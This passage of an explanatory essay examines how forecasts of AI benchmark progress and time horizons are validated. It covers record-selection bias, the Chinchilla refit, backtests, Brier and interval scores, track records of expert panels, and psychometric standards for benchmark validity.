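Forecasters often keep only models that scored higher than every earlier one. This suits the question of when the first model will reach a threshold, but a record score is partly luck. If five equally good models are each measured with a standard error of half a doubling, the highest result will be 0.58 doublings too high on average, compared with 0.28 for two models. If more companies compete for the record each year, this bias grows and makes the trend slightly too steep. Missing models can have the opposite effect at the recent end of the trend. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and its tracker had no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 as of August 2026.

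In ErnestScribbler's check, accounting for errors in human times hardly changed the doubling time but widened the intervals for individual horizons by 14%. If every recorded time is twice the true one, all the horizons double and the slope stays the same. The slope changes only if the error depends on task length. This could happen if METR gave the longest tasks to its most skilled participants, who would finish them unusually fast. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. The Bayesian reanalysis treats human times as exact and notes that this makes its credible intervals too narrow.

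A famous scaling law shows how badly a published interval can understate the error. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used three methods to work out how large a language model should be for a given training budget, and trained a model called Chinchilla accordingly. Their third method fitted this formula for the model's prediction error, or loss:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that no model can avoid. Training compute C is about 6ND. Minimizing the loss for a fixed amount of compute gives

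best N ∝ C^(β / (α + β))

The published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, give an exponent of about 0.45, and the original interval ran from 0.454 to 0.455. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from a chart and refitted the same formula. They got α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, which give an exponent of 0.51. That exponent is far outside the original interval but agrees with the results of the original team's other two methods.

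Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval as narrow as the published one would require more than 600,000 training runs, while the original team had probably run fewer than 500. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, the interval was about 35 times too narrow. A member of the original team later explained that the fitting software had stopped too early. The bootstrap could not reveal this because it ran the same software on every resample. The error grows with extrapolation. For a hundredfold increase in compute, the optimal model is 8 times as large under the original exponent and almost 11 times as large under the corrected one.

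## Forecasts checked against outcomes

An interval that is far too narrow looks the same as a correct one until someone compares it with new data. For a crossing date, this means waiting for the outcome, or forecasting an already known outcome using only data from before it occurred.

### Backtests

A backtest uses earlier data to forecast a result that is already known. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes one for AI models that make forecasts. Each question has a date in the past, and the model can search only material published before that date.

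To backtest a trend line, a forecaster fits it only to models released before a cut-off date and predicts the scores of later ones. In the invented coding data, models A, B and C had scored 20%, 35% and 50% by early 2025. A line through those scores rises by 15 points a year and predicts 65% for January 2026. Model D scored 75%, so the forecast was 10 points too low. The line reaches 90% in September 2027, eight months later than the line fitted to all four scores. The first three scores happen to lie exactly on a line, so the usual formula would have given the forecast an interval of zero width.

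Random cross-validation instead hides scores without regard to their dates. If we hide each of the four scores in turn and predict it from the other three, the errors are 6.7 points for A, 1.4 for B, 5.7 for C and 10 for D, an average of 6. Only the prediction for D is a forecast, and the method looks better than it did in the backtest because B and C lie between known scores, which makes them easy to predict.

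Hiding models at random also leaves their close relatives in the data. If a forecaster hides one model but keeps its successor, the successor's score makes the hidden score much easier to predict. This does not matter if the aim is to fill gaps in a table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hide half of a model's known scores and predict them from the rest, which is a good test of whether developers can skip some benchmarks. Neither this test nor METR's, which leaves out one task family at a time, measures how well a method would predict next year's models.

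Even a backtest that fits a method to earlier data and tests it on later data can overstate the method's accuracy, because the person who designs it usually knows which curves have predicted well. A forecast published before the outcome is stronger evidence.

### Scoring probabilities and intervals

Suppose that a forecaster gives the probability that models will pass each of five thresholds by the end of the year:

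| Stated probability | Passed? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 70% | No | 0.49 |
| 40% | Yes | 0.36 |
| 20% | No | 0.04 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Here it is 0.188. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who always said 50% would score 0.25. On one set of real-world questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Brier scores are comparable only when they come from the same questions, because easy questions produce low scores.

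A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Five forecasts are too few to check this, but the average probability in the table is 60%, and three of the five events happened. Answering 60% to every question would give the same average but a worse Brier score, 0.24, because it would not distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

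For intervals, the corresponding check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside. An 80% interval should contain the outcome 80% of the time, but a forecaster can raise coverage simply by making every interval very wide. *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (2026) therefore also uses the interval score, which penalizes both width and misses:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance from the interval to the outcome

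The interval score is the width of the forecast interval plus a penalty of 2/α for each point by which the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so the penalty is ten per point. If a model scores 82%, an interval of 50–75% gets 25 + 10 × 7 = 95, an interval of 30–95% gets 65, and an interval of 65–90% gets 25.

Prediction intervals that are reliable at short range may be less reliable at long range. *TinyCast* (2026) presents a general-purpose model for forecasting time series. The model's 80% intervals contained 83% of outcomes at short range, 67% at medium range and 60% at long range. Forecasters therefore can't assume that a method with reliable one-year intervals for AI capability will also have reliable five-year intervals.

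### Six methods and 38 models

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) backtested six methods and then published forecasts for the beginning of 2026. Each method starts from either a model's release date or its training compute. The two one-step methods use a logistic curve to predict the benchmark score directly from that input. The four two-step methods first use a straight line to predict a general measure of capability, then use a logistic curve to convert it into a benchmark score. The general measure is either the first principal component of several benchmarks or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena.

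The extra step is useful when few models have scores on the target benchmark. A forecaster can estimate the trend in Elo ratings from all rated models, and needs the benchmark scores only for the second step. However, any error in the predicted rating carries over into the predicted score.

Pimpale and colleagues ran the backtest on 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using an expanding window. They fitted to the earliest models, predicted the next ones, added those to the fit and repeated. For the published forecasts, they chose the two-step method, which predicts Elo rating from release date and then benchmark score from Elo rating.

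This backtest only weakly supports those forecasts. Pimpale and colleagues warn that some of its test windows were only two months long, while the forecasts extended about 11 months ahead. The backtest also used open models on a question-answering leaderboard, whereas the forecasts were about the leading models working as agents.

The agent forecasts cover SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. Cybench consists of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. The full RE-Bench has seven tasks, scored so that 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is a human expert baseline. Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench with a simple scaffold (the software that lets a model act as an agent), and used published results for RE-Bench. For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, they made separate forecasts for agents with a simple scaffold and for the best agents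 developers would build.

A survey from the same winter offers a comparison. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe how 421 people predicted the best scores at the end of 2025, in answers collected between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the outcomes:

| | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
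| Best score, end of 2024 | 71.7% | 35% | 0.61 |
| Pimpale and colleagues, simple scaffold | 54% | 55% | 0.73 (single forecast) |
| Pimpale and colleagues, best agents | 87% | 66% | – |
| Survey median | 88% | 62% | 1.1 |
| Best score, end of 2025 | 80.9% | 82% | 1.13 |

The simple-scaffold forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench need a separate test because record scores come from agents that developers have worked hard to improve.

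On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast for the best agents was 6 points too high, but flaws in the benchmark may explain the error. The flawed tasks found in OpenAI's audit would limit an otherwise perfect model to 83.6%, which is below the forecast. Epoch AI doubts that flaws held scores down, because it puts the benchmark's error rate at 5–10% and found that at least one model had solved 87% of the tasks. But some models had seen solutions to these tasks, so they may have solved flawed ones. If 83.6% was the real ceiling, the best model had already reached 97% of the highest possible score, and the forecast's error is weak evidence about the pace of progress.

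The other two forecasts were too low. On Cybench, Pimpale and colleagues predicted about two-thirds of the actual gain. On RE-Bench, they predicted a gain of 0.12 over the best score of 2024, and the actual gain was 0.52. The RE-Bench outcome is based on Gemini 3 Pro's scores on only five of the seven tasks, but even with zeros on the other two, its average would have been 0.81, still above the forecast. Other leading models, which nobody had tested, might have scored higher.

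Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored recent gains from letting models compute for longer before answering. Two of the three errors fit that explanation. The forecasts were still more accurate on all three benchmarks than assuming no change from the end of 2024. They did about as well as the survey median on two benchmarks and much worse on RE-Bench. But a few companies' models set all these records within one year, so the three results are closer to one independent test than to three.

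### Predicting the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6

A forecaster can also use other benchmarks to predict a result before it is published. In February 2026, before METR released a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, a blogger tried to predict it. He added four newer benchmarks to Epoch's capability index and refitted it on ten benchmarks of agentic work or difficult reasoning. He then fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of METR's time horizon for eight recent models, giving more weight to the strongest.

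The line fitted GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 very well, but this was not a test because both had been used to fit it. For Opus 4.6, the line predicted a far longer horizon than the 7.9 hours the blogger's Twitter followers expected on average. Most of the difference came from a very high score on ARC-AGI-2, the hardest benchmark according to the index. The blogger suspected that Anthropic had published the scores that made its model look best, and guessed 8.7 hours instead.

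Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark scores, including an outstanding one on ARC-AGI-2. When the blogger added the model to the index, the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 fell and that of SWE-bench Pro rose. Opus 4.6 therefore got less credit for its best result, and GPT-5.3 Codex moved slightly ahead of it. Gemini took a clear lead, with a predicted horizon of 11 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell even though the model had not changed, because so few models had scores on the newest benchmarks that adding one more could change their estimated difficulty.

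METR's corrected figure for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours. The guess of 8.7 hours was too low by about half a doubling, or two months of progress at a doubling time of 4.3 months. However, METR's 95% interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, which contains the blogger's guess, his followers' average and the 11 hours predicted for Gemini. The estimate is too imprecise to show which forecast was best.

### How surveys and expert panels have done

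The 2025 survey let respondents add 80% intervals to their forecasts. For its five benchmarks, which included OSWorld and FrontierMath, 81% of the 684 valid intervals contained the outcome, ranging from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. The overall figure is close to 80%, but it is weak evidence of good calibration because the intervals covered only five outcomes. Only 58% of intervals contained the outcome for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion against a median forecast of $16 billion.

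An accurate median can also be partly luck. The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. But OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. The overall median was accurate because these errors roughly cancelled.

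Expert panels have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks more often than they have overestimated it. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

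A reader's comment points out that this was 5 of only 15 problems. The best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three. The Wilson interval for 5 out of 15 runs from 15% to 58%, so even allowing for chance, 14% looks slightly too low. But the 2030 forecast was about three problems higher than the 2026 forecast, so reaching it early does not mean that four years of progress happened in a few weeks.

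The panel's forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon also look cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median end-of-2026 forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The best measured value when the survey opened in April was 1.5 hours. Reaching 3.4 hours by December would take one doubling every seven months, which is close to METR's trend since 2019 but much slower than the recent trend. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a value of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

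If we accept METR's figure, the 80% horizon had therefore passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the experts' with more than seven months to go. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because an 80% horizon is very sensitive to the shape of the fitted curve. Within weeks of making her January forecasts, Cotra likewise judged them much too conservative.

A longer test comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI systems achieved by 2025:

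| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 of the tournament's questions with known outcomes, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons.

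Individual participants in the tournament also failed to beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. The group medians were much more accurate than individuals, but they failed to beat it too. This supports including a trend line in any forecast. It does not show that trend lines work well for AI in particular, because many of the 38 questions were about quantities that change slowly or about rare events that did not happen.

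### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, in which AI takes over software engineering and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario placed the events of 2027 between 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing those times by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or roughly December 2027 to July 2029. The project expects slower growth in computing power and staff, so it moves the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

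The 65% depends on several judgments. Averaging the predictions by category gives 58–66%, while treating all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters prefer averaging by category because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power. Using 84% instead of 65% moves the start from December 2027 to May 2027.

Individual predictions also vary widely in accuracy. *AI 2027* predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the project's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the path in the project's original graph, which contained an error.

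The project deserves credit for publishing specific predictions and grading them in public, but it chose the measures and the weights itself. Its later update raised the pace to 70–90%, but part of the change comes from dropping some predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark ones. The 2025 survey offers some outside evidence about the people involved. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st among 413 forecasters, though it names only those who agreed to be named.

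Describing progress with a single pace also assumes that *AI 2027* has the right events in the right order and is wrong only about speed. Predictions for 2025 can hardly test this, because the scenario's most disputed claim is that progress will become much faster once AI automates AI research, which it places after 2025.

### Why panels say 2050 and trend lines say 2027

The LEAP survey that asked about time horizons also asked about artificial general intelligence. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that it exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Including the 20% chance that it does not happen this century lowers the chance by 2050 to 40% and moves the year when the chance reaches 50% to around 2057. These combined figures are rough, because medians of separate answers may not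 combine this way.

METR's trend, by contrast, reaches a 50% horizon of one working month in about 2027. The two dates refer to different events:

| | LEAP's general AI | One-month time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Mostly self-contained software tasks |
| Standard | Better than a 90th-percentile professional | Success on half the tasks |
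| Cost | At most five times that of human labor | No limit |
| Who decides | A majority of the panel | A program that marks the results |

Both dates could be right, because a model could pass the time-horizon threshold in 2027 and remain decades from the other one. The last row also affects how to read the panel's answer, which is a forecast of what panelists will later say. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report on an earlier question of this kind because it had presented the share of panelists expected to choose a scenario as the probability of that scenario.

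Forecasting panels and trend extrapolations disagree even when they address the same measure. LEAP's median expert expects the 80% time horizon to reach 8 hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expects this by 2028. If the horizon doubled every 4.3 months from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours, it would reach 8 hours in about six months. METR can settle this disagreement about the pace of progress once its tasks are long enough to measure an 8-hour horizon reliably.

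Nobody can score forecasts about general AI yet. An early indication of their accuracy will come in 2030, the deadline for a question in the 2022 tournament about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%.

### How many long-range tests there are

Most of these checks cover a year or less. Only the 2022 tournament tests forecasts of AI capability made three years ahead, and its four AI results are not independent, because the same advances in language models affected them all. No check here covers a capability forecast of five years or more. An influential forecast from 2020 used trends in computing to estimate when AI would become economically transformative. That date is still in the future, but later reviewers have compared the forecast's inputs with events. It was close on spending and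 the price of computing, but it assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to a 3.7-fold and a 243-fold improvement.

There is therefore only one independent long-range test. If we count it as a miss, and start by treating every success rate as equally plausible, the 95% credible interval for how often such forecasts succeed runs from 1% to 84%. Checking whether 80% intervals contain about 80% of outcomes, to within 10 percentage points, would take about 62 independent results. METR's series begins in 2019, so it allows only two separate three-year tests so far, and one five-year test.

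Researchers in other fields have far more forecasts to check against outcomes. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) scores birth-rate forecasts up to 15 years ahead for 432 combinations of population and starting date. These combinations overlap and are not fully independent, but there are enough of them to identify a specific weakness in one model, BayesTFR. In populations with moderately low fertility, its 80% intervals contained only about 63% of outcomes in the last five years of the forecast.

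The tournament shows that experienced forecasters can badly underestimate AI benchmark results over three years, but not whether they will do so again or how much to widen a forecast interval for 2030. A good short-term record also doesn't establish who is right about the long term. Among participants, accuracy on the questions with known outcomes had almost no correlation with views on risks by 2100.

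## What counts as validation in psychology, machine learning and forecasting

A result can meet the standards of one field and fail those of another. Forecasters test a prediction by comparing it with the outcome. Machine-learning researchers usually check whether a result holds on unseen data and whether other people can reproduce it. Psychologists mainly care about what a score means, and a correct forecast that models will score 90% on a mathematics benchmark doesn't show that they can do mathematics.

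### Reliability and validity in psychological testing

American associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement have jointly published the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* since 1966. The current edition dates from 2014, and the educational research association announced its free release (AERA, 2021).

The Standards treat reliability as the consistency of measurements when testers repeat the procedure. A common way to express it is the share of variance in scores that comes from real differences between test-takers:

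reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + error variance)

Suppose a 100-item mathematics test has a standard error of 4 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the reliability is 225 / (225 + 16), or 0.93. If we test only leading models, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the reliability falls to 9 / (9 + 16), or 0.36, although the test is the same. A reliability figure from models of all sizes therefore does not apply to a ranking of the best few.

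Validity concerns whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of test scores. According to the California State Personnel Board, whose selection manual summarizes the Standards, anyone who puts a test to a new, unvalidated use must justify that use. The manual lists five sources of evidence: test content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing. The Standards do not require all five for every claim, and professional judgment determines which ones are needed.

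### Five kinds of evidence for one claim

A 95% score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, supports only part of the claim that a model has mathematical reasoning ability, because the problems need nothing beyond basic arithmetic. A harder test can also have gaps. *Measuring what Matters* gives the example of AIME, a competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score would not show that a model can handle larger numbers.

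Response processes are the steps by which a test-taker reaches an answer. Psychologists can study them by asking people to think aloud. A model's written reasoning is similar evidence, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Evaluators can also change the questions, since a model that reasons should do about as well on new problems of the same kind. Scores drop significantly on a newer set of problems similar to GSM8K, which *Measuring what Matters* describes as a likely sign of contamination.

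Evidence on internal structure comes from the relations between items. If GSM8K measures one ability, a single factor should account for most of the correlations between its problems, which analysts can check with the fit measures used for factor models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor clearly failed to capture what eight "safety" benchmarks measure. It explained 47% of the variance in models' abilities and fit very poorly (an RMSEA of 0.32), while three factors explained 77%.

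Relations to other variables include agreement with other mathematics tests (convergent evidence) and weaker agreement with tests of different abilities (discriminant evidence). They also include how well scores predict outcomes outside the test, such as whether the model files tax returns correctly.

A school might choose an AI tutor because of its GSM8K score, then find that it solves every problem but explains the solutions badly. This consequence counts against using GSM8K to choose tutors, but not against using it to measure problem-solving. The changes listed in briefing slides on the 2014 edition of AERA's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* include a clarification of the role of consequences and a new chapter on fairness. The chapter covers removing irrelevant influences on performance, which for an AI model could include an unfamiliar answer format.

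### Do reasoning benchmarks measure reasoning?

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for convergent and discriminant evidence across 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They labeled each benchmark with the ability or safety property it claims to measure, then compared how the benchmarks rank the models. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four where answer formats distorted the results.

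Benchmarks for the same ability generally agreed, but those for different abilities often agreed just as well. To examine individual answers, Desai and colleagues fitted two item response models to each pair of benchmarks. One gave every AI model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. They then predicted answers they had left out of the fit and calculated how much the separate abilities improved the AUC:

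| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Pairs that mix a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark gain less from separate abilities than pairs of reasoning benchmarks do. If reasoning and knowledge were clearly distinct, the mixed pairs should gain more. The last row shows that the method can detect a real distinction, since models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

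This does not prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability in AI models, because the open models in the sample range from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters and differences in general capability probably dominate the correlations. Suppose a general factor explains 70% of the variance on every benchmark, and a separate reasoning factor explains another 5% on reasoning benchmarks. Two reasoning benchmarks would correlate at 0.75, and a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark at 0.70, a difference that is easy to miss with 53 models. After removing the general factor, the correlations would be 0.17 and 0. Desai and colleagues suggest this kind of adjustment for future work.

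Benchmarks can also agree partly because they collect and score answers in the same way. In a regression on reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a purported ability (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). The formats were multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, and free answers judged by a language model. Agreement between two benchmarks, such as two mathematics tests, is therefore better evidence of a shared ability when their formats differ.

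The BBQ benchmark is supposed to test social bias, but it seems to measure something else. Its accuracy score ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks did than like other bias benchmarks did. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct response is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

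### Held-out tests, code and error bars

Machine-learning researchers traditionally validate a model by training it on one part of a data set and testing it on another. Kearns traces this convention to DARPA, the US military research agency, which adopted it in the late 1980s. A held-out test shows whether what the model learned extends beyond its training examples. But if both parts come from the same source, success does not show that the model can handle a different kind of problem.

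A held-out set also loses value with repeated use. If a developer tests 20 equally good versions of a model with independent errors of 4 points, the best score will be about 7.5 points too high on average. Keeping the questions secret does not prevent this if the developer sees every score. *Measuring what Matters* warns that researchers gradually adapt their methods to popular benchmarks, even in good faith.

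Releasing code and data lets other researchers find mistakes. The team that corrected the Chinchilla scaling law had to reconstruct data from a chart because the original team had not published it. But rerunning the code only shows that the calculation gives the same result, so a benchmark with a wrong answer key can still be reproducible.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires a checklist with every paper. Authors must state whether they provide code and data, describe the experiments fully enough to reproduce them, and report suitable error bars or other information on statistical significance. Under the guidance, they should explain what variation the bars cover, how they calculated them, and whether they show standard deviations or standard errors. If five runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of their average is 0.9, so an unlabeled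 bar could show either. The guidance also advises against symmetrical bars that extend to impossible values. For example, the normal 95% interval for a score of 42 out of 43 extends above 100%.

Authors can answer "no" with a reason, and that alone does not lead to rejection. They can also satisfy the error-bar question with bars that cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same items. These bars omit the error from the choice of items, which is often the larger error when a paper claims that a model is good at mathematics in general.

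### An audit of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model helped narrow them to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected and reviewed 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one.

| Practice | Share of papers |
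|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compared it with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Almost half of the definitions that papers did give were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers assessed a random sample of 46 of the papers, and their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52, which for a yes-or-no question means agreeing 76% of the time. A moderate number of coding errors would still not turn 16% into a majority. The audit also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The 16% figure covers six conferences, so it does not measure compliance with the NeurIPS checklist.

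The eight recommendations cover the path from definition to claim:

- Define the ability and its parts precisely.
- Control for other skills, such as following a required answer format.
- Choose items that represent the whole range of tasks.
- Explain the limitations of any reused data.
- Test for contamination and keep some items private.
- Report uncertainty and justify the sample size.
- Analyze the errors models make.
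- Justify the claim that the benchmark measures the stated ability.

GSM8K meets only some of these. Its creators wrote new problems, checked them with human annotators, and reported standard deviations over multiple runs. But they did no error analysis and did not separate reading comprehension from logical reasoning, although they named both as sources of difficulty. *Measuring what Matters* concludes that GSM8K is generally valid for school mathematics and that claims about logical reasoning need more support.

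### An audit of the models that papers test

Even a valid benchmark can mislead if readers apply its results to the wrong models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models in academic papers trail the best ones available. They first published the audit in May 2026 and have since revised it.

From 112,303 search results for January 2022 to April 2026, they used a language model to select 18,574 papers that tested named models in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. For each paper, they calculated

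gap = ECI of the best model available at the time of testing − ECI of the best model the paper tested

The median gap was 10.45 ECI points, or roughly eight months of progress at the recent rate of about 15 points a year. The gap has grown by about 4 points a year. Only 21.2% of the papers on reasoning models with full text available disclosed whether reasoning was on, yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general.

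The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with full text gave a testing date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. For the 746 papers with a known date and a usable ECI score, the median was 3.52 points, or about three months. These papers are also unrepresentative, since 28% of medical papers gave a date but only 5% of coding papers did. The finding that academic papers lag is well supported, but the headline figure may be several times too large.

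Gringras and Salahshoor preregistered their audit by publicly recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Preregistration prevents researchers from trying many analyses and presenting the most striking one as the plan. They counted papers that tested a model far behind the best, left out important settings, and generalized to all AI without a human comparison. Such papers made up 8.9% of those in fields where one would expect a human comparison. The figure is 36.8% if a paper can meet the last condition by either generalizing to all AI or lacking a human comparison. Because they had registered the stricter definition as primary, they could not make the larger figure their headline result.

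Preregistration also makes it harder to hide a failed prediction. Gringras and Salahshoor expected papers with negative conclusions about AI to test models further behind the best, but found no such difference (−0.29 points, 95% interval −0.79 to 0.20).

A preregistered test can still be too easy to pass. One confirmatory hypothesis was that the median gap exceeds zero. Because the gap is measured against the best model available, it can hardly be negative unless a date is wrong, and the median is positive as long as most papers test a less capable model. The very small p-value for this hypothesis therefore adds little, and the useful evidence is the size of the gap.

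### Questions, criteria and scores in forecasting

Forecasters apply the same principle by fixing the question and their answer before the outcome is known. A forecast that gives models a 70% chance of reaching a specified score by a specified date can be compared with the result, but a statement that they will "soon master mathematics" is too vague to be proved wrong.

The question also needs fixed resolution criteria, the rules for deciding what happened. Suppose forecasters had asked whether any model would score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September 2026. GPT-6 Astra passed that mark under one harness and fell far short of it under the other, so the answer depends on a detail missing from the question. Good criteria specify the benchmark version, the harness, the source of the result, and what happens if the benchmark's owner corrects that result.

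Finally, forecasters need a proper scoring rule, one that gives the best expected score to people who report their real beliefs. The Brier score has this property. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance gets an expected score of 0.21 by reporting 70% and a worse score of 0.30 by reporting 100%. If the rule instead used the plain distance between forecast and outcome, those expected scores would be 0.42 and 0.30, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

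These rules allow forecasts to be compared fairly, but they do not show that the question was worth asking. A forecaster can get an excellent Brier score by predicting results on a benchmark that measures the wrong ability.

### Official guidance

The most detailed official guidance on these statistics is the February 2026 report by Keller and colleagues at NIST. They recommend that evaluators state whether a score refers to the fixed benchmark or to similar questions in general, then choose a method to match. They illustrate one method, the generalized linear mixed model, with results for 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks. A simple version of this method is the one-parameter item response model, with item difficulties treated as random draws from a wider population. NIST reports that the method gives narrower intervals than simple averages for accuracy on similar questions. But it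 requires more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one on reading tables and one on judging logical arguments. On the table task, their answers to the same question were more consistent, but the questions differed more from one another. Repeating each question therefore helps more on the logic task, and adding new questions helps more on the table task.

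Difficulty estimates can also raise doubts about validity. On GPQA Diamond, question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Either people and models find different questions hard, or the writers misjudged the difficulty.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* requests comments on a draft of voluntary testing practices. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST has also started a program that tests models on data they have not seen, according to the PYMNTS trade-press report *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

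A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes the interpretation of results. Under the psychological Standards, test users should justify their interpretations, so an evaluator could follow the NAAIMES document completely and still have no evidence for a claim about mathematical reasoning.

### One forecast judged by all three

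The Rosetta Stone forecast by Ho and colleagues shows how the standards differ. They predicted that the leading models would have a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

| Standard | Community | Does the forecast meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Content covers the claimed ability | Psychology | Partly: 38 benchmarks, probably weighted towards mathematics and reasoning |
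| Internal structure fits the claim | Psychology | Partly: one number explains 86% of the variance, but some errors follow domains |
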